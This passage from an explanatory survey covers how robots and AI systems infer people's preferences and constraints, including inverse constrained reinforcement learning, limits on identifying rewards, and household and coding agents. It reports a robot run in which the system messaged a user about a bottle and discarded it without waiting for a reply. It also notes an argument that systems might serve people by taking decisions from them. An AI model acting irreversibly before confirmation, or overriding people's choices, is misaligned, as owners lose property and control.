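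*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to continuous movement, using a neural network to estimate which actions are allowed. It also reuses learned constraints that belong to a place, applying them to simulated robots with different bodies and rewards.

Learned dangers are harder to reuse, because what is safe depends on how the vehicle or robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that methods for learning constraints learn to avoid situations where failure is inevitable, even if it hasn't happened yet. Suppose drivers approach a cliff at 20 metres per second in cars that can slow down by 5 m/s². They need 40 metres to stop, so they never drive that fast within 40 metres of the edge. A lorry that slows down half as quickly needs 80 metres, so it will go over the cliff if it relies on the limit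 learned from the cars. It would have to learn where the edge is and calculate the limit for its own brakes.

### One rule across several tasks

Watching people do different things in the same place can show which limits they share. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a car accident that every driver must avoid, wherever they are going. Its method generates paths that would have been better than the ones people took. If people choose well, each better path must include something forbidden, and nothing on the paths they took can be forbidden.

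For example, suppose a shortcut across the yard has three squares that the observer has never seen anyone use. If people would otherwise have taken the shortcut, at least one of the three must be off limits, but the observer can't tell which. If someone on another errand then walks over two of them, the third must be off limits.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a more flexible version that can represent constraints with neural networks. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

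1. For each task, a learner finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. The algorithm changes the constraint to penalise what the learners did but the experts did not.

All the learners share one constraint. With a single task, the algorithm can explain the expert's behaviour by banning almost everything the expert didn't do. Adding more tasks limits this, because the shared constraint can't ban a place that any of the experts needed.

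One test of this used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The ant could walk through the walls of a maze, but each step inside a wall carried a penalty that the learner didn't know about. Expert ants demonstrated ten tasks, each with a different route through the maze. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. A network trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze. The learners then matched the experts' rewards and avoided the walls about as well as the experts did.

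Recovering a constraint everywhere would take far more variety. Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it, which requires as many suitably different expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action. A 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves would need 400. The constraint must also have stopped the expert from getting more reward in each case. The researchers therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. If a robot has seen enough tasks and its new tasks come from the same mix, it should, on average, break the true constraint hardly more than the experts do. The guarantee doesn't cover an unusual task that sends the robot somewhere new.

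*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this approach to train control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a moving system within a safe region.

### When the tasks are unknown

Kim and colleagues assume that the robot knows the reward for each task. But an observer may see a car turn left without knowing where the driver is going or how much they mind being late. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

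CoCoRL relies on the fact that a mixture of safe behaviours is also safe if the limits apply to average amounts. Suppose one driver goes fast 10% of the time and never follows closely, while another never goes fast but follows closely 4% of the time. If both are within the limits, so is someone who drives like the first on half their trips and like the second on the other half. That person goes fast 5% of the time and follows closely 2% of the time. CoCoRL treats all such mixtures as safe and searches them for the best one for a new task. It doesn't require knowing what the drivers wanted or whether they drove well, as long as they drove safely.

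Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single shared penalty can't always replace a constraint. Suppose a gardener lets people cross a lawn on at most half of their trips. Crossing is worth 1 to one person and 10 to another, so both cross as often as the rule allows. A penalty of 1 would make the first person indifferent between crossing and going round, but the second would still cross every time. A penalty of 10 would make the second person indifferent but stop the first from crossing at all. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the penalty separately for each task.

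In simulated grids, CoCoRL always found safe behaviour, even when the researchers changed the goals or how reliably the robot moved. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did. The researchers then used a simulated road junction, where the program saw only left and right turns and had to go straight. CoCoRL again stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, it sometimes found no usable policy and stopped before the junction instead. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

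Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only recombine behaviours it has been shown, so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of behaviours can be guaranteed safe. The choice therefore depends on whether people's goals are known. If they are, the robot can infer constraints from the better options people passed up and leave other untried behaviour open. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish behaviour that people avoided from behaviour they had no use for.

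*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) compromises by explaining as much of the behaviour as possible with a task reward from a given set of candidates and treating the rest as the constraint. This resembles the suggestion that RLSP separate Alice's errand from what she always wants kept. Any part of the task that the candidates can't express will look like a constraint, so the result depends on which candidates are given.

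### People with different tastes

People may also have different preferences while obeying the same rules. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to learn the preferences and the rules together. In their main example, simulated walkers cross a 6-by-6 grid. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none can enter water. The program receives ten paths from each group, shuffled and unlabeled.

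The program, called MOCI, starts with a guess at each group's preferences and then repeats three steps:

1. It calculates how probable it is that each path came from each group.
2. It adjusts each group's preferences to fit the paths that probably came from it.
3. It considers the squares that nobody visited, and bans those that would make all the paths together sufficiently more probable.

Differences between the groups help separate preferences from constraints. Grass lovers might avoid rocks because they dislike them or because rocks are off limits, but the rock lovers cross them, so rocks can't be off limits. Neither group enters the water, so water may still be off limits.

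MOCI found the water and the main preferences of both groups. On a 5-by-5 grid, its constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural-network method from 2020. If every square is either open or forbidden, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong square in 25, and 0.25 means about six.

Separating the groups seems to have contributed little to this advantage. In 50 further runs, the researchers compared the full program with a version that assumed everyone had the same preferences. The average error was 0.023 for the full program and 0.027 for the simpler version, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. The full program explained the paths slightly better, but the simpler version found almost as many of the real constraints.

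MOCI also requires the number of groups as an input, and it can't learn rules that people occasionally break. The researchers hope to apply it to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but may disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. If a doctor made even one justified exception to a guideline, the current version couldn't learn that guideline as a hard constraint.

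### Places nobody had reason to visit

MOCI also banned some ordinary squares that neither group had visited. It made more of these mistakes when it had only one path to learn from. On larger grids, the same 20 paths left more squares unvisited. But more paths from the same people may not help if their errands never take them to those squares.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that several constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. A common remedy is to choose the smallest constraint that explains why people accepted a worse path. This avoids banning a corner just because nobody went there. But the corner could still be dangerous, like the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm failed to ban.

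Some newer methods look for more informative comparisons. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use safe demonstrations to learn how a robot moves near them. Their program then simulates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward and treats these as probable violations. It also checks whether the demonstrations would be the best available behaviour under the learned constraint. If a small change would have improved a path, something must have stopped the expert from making it. In simulated robot-control tasks, this method led to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, without needing examples of unsafe behaviour.

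This reasoning fails if the person didn't know about the better alternative. Suppose programmers have written hundreds of lines of code by hand when a well-known library would have done the job. A licence may forbid the library, or the programmers may never have heard of it. If they hadn't heard of it, an observer who inferred a ban would be making the same mistake about the choice set as the robot watching the peanut shopper. If the code didn't need the library, its absence would be weak evidence of either a ban or ignorance.

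An observer who can request demonstrations can do better by choosing informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses where a demonstration should start and finish to reduce uncertainty about the constraints. In the yard, a robot could ask someone to fetch a tool from the far side of the lawn, where walking around would take much longer than walking across.

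Choosing the errand well is especially important when everyone shares a preference, because adding more people or tasks may then strengthen the wrong conclusion. In MOCI's results, both groups' learned preferences counted against water, even though the program had also marked it as forbidden. Walkers who were free to enter the water but all strongly disliked it could have left much the same paths. If everyone in an office avoids a cold meeting room, a robot may likewise conclude that the room is closed to staff. When every other room is full, people who merely dislike the cold will probably use the cold room, while people told to keep out will go elsewhere.

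## What observed behaviour cannot settle

Some ambiguities are harder to remove than the one about the cold meeting room, because the competing explanations predict the same behaviour however long anyone watches. Suppose a robot knew how often a person would take each action in every situation that could arise in their home. It would have nothing left to learn by watching, but it still could not work out what the person wants without further assumptions.

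### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the window in Dana's office is either shut or open, and every hour she either leaves it as it is or moves it. She doesn't care whether it is open, but the window is stiff, so moving it lowers her reward by 1. A reward an hour from now counts for 0.9 times as much as one now. In the noisily rational model with b = 1, she moves the window in 27% of hours, whether it is shut or open.

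Other rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. To construct them, we give each state a "potential", which can be any number, and adjust the reward for each action:

new reward = old reward + 0.9 × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Computer scientists call this potential-based reward shaping. If the potential is 0 for a shut window and 10 for an open one, the rewards become:

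| Dana's action | Original reward | Adjustment | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens it | −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 8 |
| Leaves it open | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Shuts it | −1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −11 |

Someone with the new rewards would behave just like Dana, even though the rewards seem to describe a person who loves opening the window and hates shutting it. She gains 9 by opening the window. An hour later she either loses 10 by shutting it, or loses 1 by leaving it open and faces the same choice the hour after that. Either way, her later losses, discounted to the moment she opens the window, total 9 and cancel the gain.

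With any number of states and actions, the adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (sum over next states s′ of p(s′ | s, a) h(s′)) − h(s)

where h is the potential, β is the discount factor (0.9 for Dana) and p describes the dynamics. Rawat and Rust explain that if an observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor but nothing about the rewards, noisily rational behaviour determines the rewards only up to a term of this kind. Counting shows why something has to be missing. Dana has four rewards, but her behaviour supplies only two numbers, which are how often she opens a shut window and how often she shuts an open one. The two potentials account for the difference.

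The ambiguity does no harm if a robot only needs to predict what Dana will do with this window. It also does no harm if somebody oils the hinges and reduces the penalty for moving the window by 0.5, because both sets of rewards then predict that she will move it in 38% of hours. Rawat and Rust cite studies that identify other predictions that are the same for every reward function fitting the observed behaviour.

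The two sets of rewards predict different behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose the catch breaks, and the window falls shut as soon as Dana opens it. Under the original rewards, she still opens it in 27% of hours. Under the new ones, she would get the loan without repaying it, so she would open the window in 99.97% of hours. A robot that had learned the new rewards might spend the day opening the window for her. For the same reason, a reward function that reproduces drivers' current routes may fail to predict what they will do when a road closes, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns. A robot's arrival can itself change the dynamics, since it can shut the window for Dana.

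The observer may not know the discount factor either. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites a 2002 result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who showed that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor from current rewards without some restriction on preferences. Suppose a tenant has one chance to seal a draughty door, which would bring a benefit of 1 a month from next month on. If the discount factor is 0.9, so that each month counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the benefit adds up to 9. A tenant who dislikes the job by 10 would then be 1 worse off for doing it. If the discount factor is 0.5, the benefit adds up to 1, and a tenant who dislikes the job by 2 would also be 1 worse off. The patient tenant who hates the job and the impatient one who minds it less will each seal the door with probability 0.27.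 If the draught were twice as bad, the patient tenant would almost certainly seal the door, and the impatient one would do so half the time.

### Mistakes that look like tastes

Evans and colleagues' model made assumptions about how people choose routes, which let them infer that someone hadn't known the noodle shop was closed. In general, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce the same behaviour.

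Suppose someone gives a fern plant food every week. Each feed costs them 1 in money and trouble, and its benefit to them is

benefit = believed increase in the fern's chance of survival × value of the fern

Suppose one person thinks the food raises the chance by 50 percentage points and values the fern at 4, so the benefit is 2. Another thinks it raises the chance by 10 points but values the fern at 20, so the benefit is also 2. With b = 1, both people feed the fern in 73% of weeks.

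Suppose the true increase is 10 points, and a robot assumes that both people know this. It will conclude that the fern is worth 20 to each of them. For the first person, it has mistaken a false belief about plant food for a strong attachment to the fern. If the fern falls ill and only a treatment that costs 10 can save it, the robot will buy the treatment for the first person, even though the fern is worth only 4 to them.

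Economists often make the same assumption as this robot and call it rational expectations. It lets them estimate people's beliefs from what actually tends to happen. Rawat and Rust also describe the opposite approach, in which researchers assume they know the rewards and infer the beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. The researchers assigned a value of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. They could then estimate how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. This approach works much less well in a home, where nobody has specified the rewards.

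Sometimes an observer can recover part of the answer. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much to find out before they choose, since paying attention takes effort. In the paper's simplest case, researchers can recover one part of people's preferences almost regardless of their initial beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong. Another part depends on the initial beliefs, and researchers who don't know them can recover only some of its features. If researchers can determine all the preferences, they can also recover the beliefs from people's choices, including mistaken beliefs.

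### Planners and rewards

In all these examples, the observer knew how people get from wishes and beliefs to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, don't assume this knowledge. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour the "planner", which includes a person's biases as well as their ability to reason. The observer has to infer the planner and the reward function together.

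For someone who always puts their mug on the papers, all of these combinations fit:

| Planner | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | The papers to stay in place |
| Always picks the worst option | The papers to blow away |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
| Picks whatever scores highest at that moment | To do exactly what they do |

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

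Less extreme planners can also be impossible to tell apart. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that someone with hidden tastes and someone who deliberately varies their choices can be equally likely to produce any given record of choices, even when each decision affects the next.

The ambiguity about planners is in one way worse than the one about potentials, because observing a person in new environments does not help resolve it. Dana's behaviour with the broken catch would show which rewards were hers. But someone who always fails at the opposite goal behaves exactly like someone who always succeeds at the original one, whatever the window or office.

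Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues about robots that receive corrupted rewards to show that the possible losses are large. Whatever a robot does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, watching the person cannot rule out that reward function.

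The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advert persuades people to buy something they would be better off without. A system that assumes people always choose well will take the purchases as proof that they wanted the product, while one that allows for mistakes can conclude that the advert led them to choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function poorly. They admit that, oddly, failing to make an irrational person fully rational also counts as overriding under this definition. They also point out that a system trying to serve an irrational person's goals would often do better by taking decisions away from them.

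### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
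2. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. For example, "score 1 for whatever this person would do, and choose the highest score" adds only a few lines to a description of what the person does.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.
4. A reasonable pair must contain more information than the behaviour does, because it also specifies which actions were mistakes and how serious they were.

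The first three steps have proofs, as long as the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. Without this condition, someone could design a language in which any pair they liked was the shortest. The fourth step is an informal argument. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the exact size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values.

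If the fourth step is right, preferring simpler explanations favours the wrong answer. The usual rule halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra binary digit in its program. A reasonable pair that is 50 digits longer than an absurd one would start out about a quadrillion times less probable, and no observation could change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard absurd pairs, but not a mixture that follows one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

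### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the same reasoning would also rule out using Occam's razor in physics, where it works well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and they could also fit every event with no laws and a very long list of conditions. Some step in the argument must therefore be wrong, and the fourth is the obvious candidate. If brains calculate actions from something like a reward function, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may include that calculation, and the true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones.

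That is possible, but it would only produce a tie. The first three steps would still place the absurd pairs and the reversed pair within a few lines of the minimum, so simplicity would not identify the true pair.

The comparison with physics also fails because two accounts of a person's preferences can fit the same behaviour but call for different actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the original paper, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever show which is right, but that makes no practical difference, because we can use either to make predictions. But a robot that thinks the mug's owner is good at protecting papers will help to hold them down, while a robot that thinks the owner is bad at scattering them will open a window.

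Others doubt that people have a reward function in their heads at all. If they don't, there is no hidden fact for the observer to miss. But a robot still needs some way to decide which of a person's actions to help with and which to treat as slips.

The most practical reply is that modest assumptions about people rule out the absurd cases. In the noisily rational formula, the reversed pair is a person with a negative b, since b × r stays the same when both change sign. A positive b means only that people tend to choose what they want over what they don't, which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice, and they argue that people must already share such assumptions because they often agree about what others want. They claim that these assumptions do not come from observation.

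Modest assumptions about people's competence are less useful for settling ordinary disagreements about what someone wants. Suppose a person regularly makes 20 different yes-or-no choices, and each might be either what they want or a systematic mistake. That gives 2^20, or about a million, possible interpretations. If we assume that at most one choice is a mistake, only 21 are left, but we still don't know whether there is a mistake or which choice it is. The observers who judged whether someone preferred doughnuts or the café surely all thought that people are mostly competent, yet they split almost evenly.

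### Two worlds with the same records

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, study language models that draw on an archive of someone's diaries, messages and earlier AI summaries. Suppose two possible worlds would produce such archives with exactly the same probabilities, but the person prefers a different action in each. The paper shows that any method that uses only the archive will then be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

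The archive looks the same in both worlds, so the method chooses each action with the same probability in both. Let q₀ be the probability that it chooses the action that is right in the first world, and q₁ the probability that it chooses the one that is right in the second. These cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less.

If the papers are the only free spot on the desk every morning, observation cannot settle why the owner puts a mug on them. The owner may want a paperweight, or may want the robot to wash the mug. If the robot leaves the mug there 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. Watching for longer would not change either error rate.

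The limit applies to the worse of the two worlds, so a robot can still do well on average. If 95% of owners with full desks want a paperweight, a robot that always leaves the mug will be wrong for only 5% of them. The robot may also leave the mug as the safer action, since scattered papers are worse than a dirty mug. But it has to get the 95% figure from something other than watching this owner's mornings.

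Alpay and Alpay give the example of a person deciding whether to join a church. Two worlds contain the same messages and reports of feelings, but differ in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. The ideal decision rule they propose would return "unresolved". They stress that this is different from advising the person to postpone the decision, because postponing is also an action, which the person may or may not want.

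Copies of old records can make an archive look more informative than it is. If an AI model guesses someone's motive and five later summaries repeat the guess, it still has only one source. Alpay and Alpay tested how repetition affects a small public language model, using 32 invented cases, each with an original record and a yes-or-no question. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the options, for a total of 64 answers. When the sources had labels, the model got 45 answers right. Adding one summary that contradicted the record reduced this to 34, and adding five copies reduced it to 32, the score expected from guessing. Removing the summaries before the model saw them kept the score at 45. Today's leading models are far larger and may be harder to mislead, but the small model's mistakes show why a system should count independent sources instead of repetitions.

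### What adds information

New environments can remove the ambiguity about potentials. While Dana's catch is broken, the window ends up shut whatever she does, so how often she opens it depends only on the immediate rewards. If she still opens it in 27% of hours, opening must cost her 1 compared with leaving it shut. That is true only if the two potentials are equal, and equal potentials add the same constant to every reward. Rawat and Rust report a general version of this result from 2021. An observer who sees someone in two environments whose dynamics differ enough can recover that person's rewards up to a constant.

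The environments have to differ in a way that separates the possible explanations. A rubbish bin would have helped to show whether Alice disliked batteries, and a large enough incentive separates a ban from a mild dislike, but we would learn nothing from moving Dana to an identical office. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that researchers who work with simulators can create any variation they like, whereas economists mostly have to use what people happened to do. A household robot is closer to the economist's position, since its owner will not want it to break the window to learn about potentials.

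Giving people information is often a gentler experiment. If the robot tells both fern owners that plant food raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and they believe it, the benefit expected by the person who overestimated the effect drops from 2 to 0.4. With b = 1, that person will now feed their fern in 35% of weeks, while the one who loves ferns will still feed theirs in 73%. The robot learns something about the owners' values and also corrects one owner's mistake.

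Observing people in different company can separate what they want for themselves from what they do for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the formula

total reward = own reward + altruism × average of the others' own rewards

Suppose Ann makes coffee whenever she works with Ben. The coffee is worth 2 to Ben, and Ann's behaviour suggests that making it is worth 2 to her in total. She might want the coffee herself and not care about Ben, or not want it and care about him as much as about herself. When she works with Cara, who never drinks coffee, making it turns out to be worth 1 to her. Her own reward is therefore 1, and her altruism, the weight she gives to Ben's reward, is 0.5, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. This weight can be negative for someone who enjoys getting in other people's way.

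This example assumes that the observer knows what coffee is worth to Ben and Cara. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the observer doesn't need to know this in advance if each person appears in two groups that differ enough. The observer can then recover each person's altruism exactly and each person's own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that people know what the others want, are equally altruistic towards everyone, and respond to one another in a noisily rational way.

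They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked at a time. Their program received 1,000 recordings, either all of the same pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, these were the errors:

| What the program inferred | One pair | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Chefs' own rewards | 0.225 | 0.016 |

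Both cases used the same amount of data, so the improvement came from variety. But the size of the benefit depends on the method. In a separate test on random games, another of their programs reduced its error for altruism only from 0.059 to 0.040 with data from more groups.

People can also say what they want. If owners tell the robot correctly 90% of the time, whichever outcome they want for the mug, a robot that follows their answer will be wrong only 10% of the time in either case. This assumes that people usually know what they want and say so honestly. Someone who always failed to achieve their goals would presumably fail to describe them too. Alpay and Alpay distinguish mentioning a preference from giving permission to act on it. A diary entry in which the owner wonders about getting rid of the mug does not authorise a robot to throw it out.

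The way someone reaches a decision can reveal their intent when the decision doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger, and she decides to call his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that, and the parts of a human brain don't have labels at all.

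### Choosing assumptions

Where none of this is possible, the observer has to rely on assumptions. Economists often assume that they already know the reward for one action in every state. Suppose Dana doesn't mind moving the window, but loses 1 for each hour that begins with it open. A researcher assumes that leaving the window alone is always worth 0. The rewards that fit her behaviour are then −9 for opening the window and 9 for shutting it. These rewards predict her behaviour perfectly, but they represent her dislike of an open window as strong feelings about moving it. A robot with these rewards would gain 9 each time it shut the window, so it would collect more reward if gusts of wind kept blowing the window open.

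No amount of ordinary observation could expose this error, because the assumption sets the values that behaviour does not determine. The assumption therefore needs support from outside the data. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth 0 from then on. That is easier to defend than the assumption about the window, since someone who has stopped reading gets nothing more from the story.

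Stronger assumptions can be safer if behaviour can contradict them. Suppose the observer assumes that Dana's rewards depend only on whether the window is open, not on what she does to it. If she tends to leave a shut window alone because she likes it shut, she should be quick to shut an open one. If she leaves it alone because it is stiff, she is equally reluctant to open or shut it. No rewards of the assumed kind fit that behaviour, so the observer learns that the assumption was wrong.

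When such an assumption is true, what a program learns can still apply after the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust describe a method that recovers rewards up to a constant if the rewards depend only on the state and each action always has the same result. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A program that had only learned to imitate an expert failed completely, while one that had learned a reward function with this method found a new way to crawl.

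## How robots and coding agents treat what people left in place

A system can also draw its assumptions about people from text. Language models learn from huge amounts of writing about desks, kitchens and code, so they can often predict that a house of cards matters to someone and an apple core doesn't, without simulating how either got onto the table. Most current robots and coding agents rely on this learned common sense. It covers far more objects than RLSP's small grids did, but it reflects what people in general want, which may not be what the owner of a particular desk or the author of a particular program wanted.

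### A Lego car on a messy desk

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, but a robot might take it apart and put the bricks away. The right action depends on details such as whether the car is a model with over 1,000 pieces or something a toddler put together. The robot may not see these details at first, for example because a bag is hiding part of the car.

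Their system combines a language model with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images:

1. The system starts with a list of the objects on the desk.
2. For each object, the language model thinks about how to tidy it and asks a yes-or-no question that would help it decide, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
3. The language model chooses the front, back, left, right or top of the object, and the robot takes a close-up from there.
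4. The vision-language model answers the question from the close-up.
5. After up to five rounds of questions, the language model picks one of several ways to deal with the object.

In the second step, the language model might reason that a toy car should be put away but a car somebody built should stay on display. This resembles the earlier argument that effort is evidence of value. But the system doesn't estimate how long the car took to build, or what the desk would look like if nobody cared about it.

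To test the system, Kwon and colleagues collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, mostly office desks, in a dataset called MessySurfaces. Each object came with five possible actions. For a cup, these were to leave it if it was clean and empty, put it on a coaster if it held a drink, wash it if it had dried residue inside, organise its contents if it held pens, or throw it away if it was cracked. The most popular choice among five annotators counted as the correct answer.

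After five rounds, the system beat a version that asked no questions by an average of 27.7%. It also beat a version that asked plain factual questions, such as what colour a cup was, by 5%, and one without close-ups by 6%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reported overall gain of 12.9% is the average of these three comparisons. The results are therefore good evidence that a robot should find out more before it acts, but weaker evidence that it needs close-ups or well-chosen questions. In a test with a real robot arm, the gains were between 13.5% and 18%, but the researchers had chosen the 11 objects so that the right answer would be clear.

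The system used GPT-4 and an early vision-language model, so its scores are weak evidence of what robots can do now. A more lasting finding is that the annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time on average. Even a person who could see every close-up often missed the majority answer, partly because people differ over what counts as dirty. When Kwon and colleagues added information about preferences to eight questions that both this person and the system had answered wrong in the same way, accuracy improved by 86% on average.

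The correct answers also came from the annotators, not the desks' owners. A robot with a perfect score would do what most strangers would, such as throwing out a cracked cup that the owner keeps because it belonged to her grandmother.

### Household robots in 2026

Newer robots still depend mostly on common sense, but often combine it with written rules. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system in which a vision-language model controls a robot by calling tools such as "pick up" and "ask the user". In one recorded run, the robot waited until nobody was at a desk that still had things on it, then loaded a page of rules about what to remove and keep. It classified an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish and left the laptop, a charging power bank and everything it was unsure about. It messaged the user about the bottle, then threw it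 away without waiting for a reply.

Leaving uncertain items alone protects things the robot can't classify, but not things it confidently misclassifies. Someone who was saving the bottle for a craft project would have lost it unless they read the message in time. In 93.3% of 90 cases, the system correctly judged whether a physical action had succeeded, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often it was right about what was rubbish.

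*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated homes. In one set of tasks, the robot received context, such as a user's preferences or rules for sorting waste, and had to touch the object that fitted. The best system, which used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80 out of 100. In another set, the robot had to explore and work out which objects needed attention, and the best system touched only 37% of them. Scores were lower still when robots had to complete whole jobs without a list of tasks, and the best score for tidying a room was 20.7. Much of this was due to poor execution, since robots often got stuck repeating one failed action. These scores mostly measure how much useful work a robot did, so a low score doesn't mean it disturbed things people wanted left alone.

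Other robots treat the present arrangement as a record of what the owner wants. The robot in *RoboTidy* (2025) scans what each container in its workspace holds and sorts new objects to match. If someone has dropped a sock in the toy box, this method could treat that as a preference. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* points out that earlier methods typically assume everything already in the room is in its proper place. Its system allows for misplaced objects, passes uncertain decisions to a language model, and declines to place objects that don't belong in the room.

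Even when every object is where its owner wants it, a robot has to work out which features of the arrangement matter. Suppose a shelf has boxes of tea on the left and tins of soup on the right, and the robot is holding a tin of tea. The tin should go on the left if the owner sorts by contents and on the right if the owner sorts by packaging. *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a description of each object's contents, packaging, orientation and edibility, and asks it to infer how the shelf is organised.

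They compared this with a simple score that gave all four attributes equal weight. Equal weights can go wrong when an object matches its neighbours in several incidental ways but not in the one that matters. The researchers generated shelves on which one attribute followed a pattern and the others were random, then measured how well each method's placements fitted, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Attribute that followed a pattern | Language model | Equal weights |
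|---|---|---|
| Contents | 72 | 68 |
| Packaging | 83 | 78 |
| Edible or not | 70 | 66 |
| Upright or lying down | 51 | 41 |

The language model did better each time, but no person had arranged these shelves. The test shows that the model can find a regular feature among random ones. On a real shelf, a regular feature may also be accidental. Tins usually stand upright because they would roll on their sides, and the owner may never have thought about it.

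### Following the code that is already there

A coding agent that adds to an existing program faces the same question as the robot with the tin of tea. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to find out how four agents answer it. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

Most trials used a small task-management program that the researchers had written. It had six files that handled requests, three for tasks and three for projects. The agent had to add a way to fetch a single task. The researchers looked at six details that a programmer could reasonably write in two ways, such as whether to return a task's identifier as a number or as text. The tests of the agent's code accepted both, so the agent's choice showed only which form it preferred or had copied.

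The researchers first removed all six files, leaving the agents no example to follow. The four agents shared a default for each detail, such as numbers for identifiers, and chose it in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then restored the files, with every one using the form the agents did not choose by default. The agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 trials.

When the files disagreed, it mattered a great deal which ones used the alternative form:

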